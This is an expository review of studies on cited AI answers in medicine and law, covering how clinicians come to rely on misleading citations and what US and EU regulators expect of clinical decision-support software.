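Several agents may share the work on a report, with one planning it, others searching and writing notes, and another turning the notes into prose. Any of them can introduce a wrong citation. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare each sentence of the final report with the plan, the notes and the list of verified links. If the notes are right and the sentence is wrong, the error came from the writing step, and a better search won't fix it. This check is possible only if the tool keeps the intermediate notes.

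### Why studies disagree

Retrieval greatly improved GPT-4o's answers in one study but didn't help in another. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, an earlier study by the team behind the neurology allowlist test, GPT-4o answered 60% of questions correctly by itself and 87% with the relevant guidelines. In the study by Kim and colleagues, its answers were slightly worse with retrieval. The neurology questions came from the guidelines that GPT-4o searched, so those guidelines always contained the answers. Kim and colleagues used questions written independently of their collection, and the search often returned nothing useful. A hospital's results should be closer to the first study for questions that its guidelines answer, and closer to the second for other questions.

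The unit of scoring matters almost as much. The answers in the study by Kim and colleagues contained about 20 checkable statements each. If every statement has a 97% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is:

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

One study could find that 97% of a tool's statements are correct while another finds an error in nearly half of the same tool's answers. Errors tend to cluster in answers to difficult questions, which narrows the gap between the two error rates. Longer answers still give a tool more chances to make an error, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

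Judges also differ in what they call a hallucination. In the first round of the oral cancer study, surgeons found hallucinations in 1.3% of the answers that Mistral gave without the guideline. In the second part, the automated judge found them in 36%. The surgeons rated Mistral's accuracy at only 2.63 out of 5 in the first round, so they noticed that many answers were poor but apparently marked most of the poor answers as inaccurate without also marking them as hallucinated. By the surgeons' first-round figures, the customized ChatGPT with the guideline hallucinated more often (7.3%) than Mistral without it, the opposite of what the later comparison found.

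In law, a stricter standard can change the result just as much. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited source must not only exist but also have authority over the question in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date. A vendor that counts only invented cases can accurately report a hallucination rate near zero for a tool that would fail on one question in six by Magesh and colleagues' standard.

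Finally, the reference may be incomplete or out of date. Kim and colleagues counted a passage as irrelevant if it supported none of the must-have facts, even if it contained something else a patient would want to know. Short reference answers therefore partly explain the low precision of their search. The oral cancer guideline dates from 2021, and a model that gave newer and better advice could lose marks for contradicting it. A specialist should read a sample of such answers before an evaluator counts them as drift, because some may be right.

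## How people use source labels, and what regulators expect of them

Tools show sources partly so that readers can catch the errors the tools still make. This works only if people read the sources and notice when a passage doesn't support the answer. Two experiments from 2026 tested this, one with physicians and one with members of the public. The results matter legally in the United States, because a tool can avoid regulation as a medical device partly by letting clinicians review the basis of its advice.

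### Physicians with a cited assistant

Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, an assistant for dermatology questions, for *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Its collection contains 72 European guidelines, a standard textbook and 7,936 case reports. One language model searches the collection up to three times, checking after each search whether the passages are sufficient. A second model answers from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used.

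The passages added little to the strongest model's accuracy. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-5 scored 92.7% without them and 93.0% with them, while the weaker Gemma 3 rose from 76.9% to 85.5%. The gains were larger on questions drawn from case reports published after the models' training, at 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 22.7 for Gemma 3. When a strong model's training already covers the material, the main benefit of citations has to be that people can check them.

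These comparisons leave out every question for which the search model rated the passages insufficient, so they cover only 2,207 of the 4,855 exam questions (45.5%) and 437 of the 998 case questions (43.8%). The questions given to the physicians came from the same favorable part of the exam set. In daily use, a tool would also receive the other questions and would have to refuse them or answer from weaker passages.

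In the experiment with physicians, CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that a hospital could run on its own computers, and cited only guidelines and the textbook. The 46 physicians came from 21 countries and answered 16 questions each, for a total of 736 decisions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages. They rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

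The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they answered the questions a second time with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones, and only one physician did worse overall. Nobody answered a second time without CORA, or with a textbook or search engine, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering their answers or from having any guideline text to read.

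The physicians judged 60.6% of individual citations supportive across the 192 questions that three of them rated. For 80.2% of those questions, at least two of the three found at least one supportive citation. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions with this apparent support and on 65.8% of the rest, so apparent support was a useful sign of a correct answer. But these percentages correspond to 24 wrong answers, 11 of which also had apparent support.

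### When the advice is wrong

An average gain can hide people abandoning correct answers, so Chanda and colleagues used two measures of reliance from earlier research. *Relative AI reliance* covers cases in which the physician was wrong at first and the assistant was right:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong answers changed to the assistant's correct answer}}{\text{all wrong answers where the assistant was correct}}$$

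*Relative self-reliance* covers cases in which the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct answers the physician kept}}{\text{all correct answers where the assistant was wrong}}$$

Ideally both would be 100%. A physician who always copied the assistant would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. In the study, the physicians scored 64.3% and 64.6%, so they were not simply deferring to CORA. The scores changed sharply with whether a physician saw support in the citations:

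| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The second row is based on only 48 decisions. If four more physicians had kept their answers, 8 of 23 would have become 12 of 23, or 52%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without), but they don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

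It is less certain that the citations caused this asymmetry. Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. Each physician saw CORA's answer and then decided whether a passage was supportive. A physician who was unsure of the first answer might have been more likely both to see a passage as supportive and to change the answer. The abstract says the citations created the asymmetry, but the limitations section acknowledges that the evidence is observational.

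Still, citations could plausibly mislead when the cited passage covers the right disease and drug but lacks the fact that settles the question. For instance, it might recommend a drug for rosacea with pustules when the patient has only redness. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

Resisting the advice also led physicians to reject correct answers. When no citation seemed supportive and only one side was right, CORA was right in 50 cases and the physician in 25. In these cases, physicians kept 23 correct answers by distrusting CORA, but also kept 33 wrong ones that it would have corrected. CORA was right in 87.5% of all the decisions, so physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. Teaching them to be more suspicious in general could therefore lower their accuracy. They would benefit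 more from citations that help them tell good advice from bad.

Chanda and colleagues suggest testing tools that warn when the search was weak, or that distinguish passages that support the answer from those that only cover the same subject. The second kind of tool needs an automatic support check, which can make the same mistake as the physician.

### Passages, full text or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of help for checking an answer. They recruited 162 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing site and showed them answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, including where each study took place and what it found. The researchers deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and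 the third read an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But people who read the explanations accepted far more answers, and they were significantly worse at spotting the wrong ones. The size of that effect follows approximately from the table. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, *A* is the share of correct judgments and *B* is the share of answers accepted, then the share of errors people caught is:

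$$d = \frac{A - B + 0.3}{0.6}$$

This gives about 74% with the full article, 81% with passages and 40% with explanations. The explanations hardly lowered overall accuracy because they also led people to accept nearly all the correct answers. When a tool is usually right, average accuracy can change little even if people catch far fewer of its errors.

Part of the effect comes from how the researchers produced the explanations. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Even so, it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong. A model told to look for errors might have helped people more, so the result applies to explanations written to defend an answer. Many chatbots write similar explanations when a user asks them to explain their advice.

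For answers that summarized several parts of an article, accuracy appeared lower with passages than with the full text, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A tool can offer both by showing the passage first, with a link to the same version of the whole document.

Source passages helped the public find errors in the study by Irons and colleagues, but physicians in the CORA study often followed wrong advice that came with passages. The kind of error probably explains much of this difference. Irons and colleagues planted answers that contradicted the article, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Canada, and a reader could spot the error by comparing two place names. CORA's wrong answers came from a model that was given the passages, and it is much harder to recognize that a true passage doesn't settle a medical question. Showing the source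 may therefore help readers catch a misquoted dose more reliably than a correctly quoted dose that is wrong for the patient.

Both studies also made sure people looked at the evidence. Chanda and colleagues required a rating for every citation, and Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the supporting information. A doctor in a busy clinic may never open the link, so error detection in practice could be worse than in either study.

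### Labels that name the origin

Neither experiment tested a provenance label such as "Hospital drug database, reviewed March 2023". Chanda and colleagues hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that the physicians would judge the text rather than the institution behind it. Their results show how people respond to the content of a citation, but not whether they would trust it more if it were labeled as coming from a curated source.

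A source label might lead a doctor to ignore a wrong dose because it is marked "web page", or to accept one because it is marked "curated". Language models often follow a wrong answer when a prompt attributes it to a verified source, but that doesn't show how a trained clinician would respond.

Chanda and colleagues cite related work on trust. In a 2025 study by Ding and colleagues, citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the citations were randomly selected. The participants were not experts, and people who say they trust an answer may not change a decision because of it. Carl and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized evaluation of source attribution and clinicians' trust in urological cancer care. More trust is an improvement only if the tool is reliable, so a study of labels also has to measure what people do when the advice is wrong.

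A direct test would randomly vary the label, whether the advice is correct and whether the passage supports it. It would also have to be large. If a "curated" label reduced the share of physicians who keep a correct answer after receiving wrong advice from 80% to 65%, detecting that drop with the usual statistical power of 80% would take about 138 such decisions in each of two groups. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians with a correct answer received wrong advice in only 48 of the 736 decisions. At that rate, the test would need more than 260 physicians answering 16 questions each. Planting wrong advice more often, as Irons and colleagues did, would reduce this number considerably.

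### Cited answers inside hospital records

Hospitals already offer such tools to many clinicians. On December 3, 2026, OpenEvidence announced that any US hospital could connect the company's service to its electronic records for free (Hughes, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, 2026). The offer covers any record system and has no license or integration fees (Pennic, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*, 2026).

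The Taiwanese news article *OpenEvidence*, citing a JAMA Network paper, reports that the service had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and more than 703,000 in June 2026. The article also reports that more than 65% of US physicians use it. Clinicians at the University of Texas Medical Branch have been able to open it from inside the patient record since March, and UTMB (2026) reports strong growth in users and questions. These figures don't show how often clinicians check the service's citations.

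### The FDA's four criteria

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain decision-support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated January 29, explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. Software has to meet all four criteria:

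1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as patient records, studies or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations and not rely primarily on them.

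A tool that advises patients fails the third criterion, so the FDA treats it as a device. Under other policies, though, the agency chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software. The guidance isn't binding, so developers can meet the legal criteria in other ways.

The guidance gives developers a legal reason to vet their sources. It repeatedly refers to "well-understood and accepted sources", which include peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and medical textbooks. In one example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that drafts a summary and a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, but it would if the diagnosis relied on information that nobody could verify as coming from accepted sources. A curated base or a PubMed search should fit this description fairly easily. Developers would probably find it harder to defend answers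 that a tool produces by falling back on the open web or model memory.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers:

- state who should use the software and for which patients;
- list the information that the software needs;
- describe in plain language how it reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it did in validation studies;
- show the relevant facts about the patient, including anything missing or unexpected.

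Users should also be able to identify the underlying sources, for example by a guideline's date or version, and the most important information should come first. A tool that keeps the provenance record for drug X could supply the version and date automatically. The tool would still need validation results, because a label on a single statement can't provide them.

The FDA considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency previously discussed this limit under the third criterion and still hasn't defined "time critical". A developer therefore can't be sure whether a question about a dose on a busy ward would count as time critical.

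### Testing the FDA's assumption

The FDA recognizes *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. It argues that the bias grows under time pressure, when people can't consider other information. The fourth criterion is based on the assumption that clinicians can use their own judgment if they have enough time and can clearly see the basis for a suggestion.

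In Chanda and colleagues' study, a partial test of that assumption, access to the basis for the advice was not enough to produce a reliable review. Physicians had to rate every cited passage before deciding, but they still gave up most of their correct answers when a passage seemed to support wrong advice.

The study didn't include everything the FDA recommends. The physicians couldn't see the names of the sources, and nobody told them whether CORA was right. Validation results might have made them more careful, since CORA's answer was wrong in one decision out of eight, or more deferential, since CORA was more accurate than they were. The planned session of 20 to 30 minutes allowed less than two minutes per question, which may be too little for a hard case, though many clinicians have no more time than that.

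The legal criterion concerns what the software is for, not how well clinicians' reviews turn out. A tool could correctly identify every guideline, with its version and date, and still cite passages that don't establish its advice. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests. A useful test would include wrong recommendations and report relative self-reliance, with a separate figure for cases where the citations seem to support the advice. Average accuracy would not be enough, because it improved in the CORA study despite the harmful reversals.

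The FDA advises explaining how the software applied its logic to the patient. The easiest way to do this is to have the language model write a justification, but that kind of text made people in Irons and colleagues' study miss more errors. One of the FDA's examples is more promising. In it, software that lists treatments for kidney failure shows how the patient's details match each guideline's criteria and which expected details are missing. Ordinary code can produce this comparison from structured data, and a doctor can check it line by line.

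### Source attributes in US health-record software

Another US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), runs a voluntary certification program for electronic health records. Its rules require certain tools to come with "source attributes". These mostly describe the tool as a whole and don't show where each statement in an answer came from. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* counts 13 attributes for evidence-based tools and 31 for predictive tools, such as a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis.

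The 31 attributes for predictive tools are often called a model card. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) says they cover who built and paid for the tool, which patients it suits, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs and plans for maintaining it. Certified software has had to provide them since January 2025. In a February 2026 letter, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to a nutrition label.

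ONC is now withdrawing the requirement through a new rule, HTI-5, which eliminates the model cards, as Pennic reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The rule removes 14 of the program's 60 criteria and revises seven, whereas the original proposal would have removed 34. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation.

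The rule appeared in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026. Most of it takes effect on December 27, and a few amendments follow on January 1, 2027. Developers of guideline-based tools should check the final text to see what happens to the separate list of 13 attributes.

The FDA still recommends that software seeking to stay outside device regulation provide validation results and a description of the underlying data, while ONC will no longer require certified record systems to make similar information available for predictive tools. A hospital can still ask for this information in a purchasing contract. It should also ask how often the tool's citations support its statements, which a model card need not cover.

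### European rules

The European Union regulates more of this software as medical devices. Its Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, has no direct equivalent of the US exclusion for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. The regulation generally places device software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI systems that need this kind of assessment as high-risk. Their developers must provide instructions for use and design the systems so that people can interpret the output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in late 2025, so developers need to check the current text and dates.

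Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Chanda and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy despite their training in AI literacy. The suggestions had no citations, so the trial doesn't show whether the same training would help physicians judge a misleading source.
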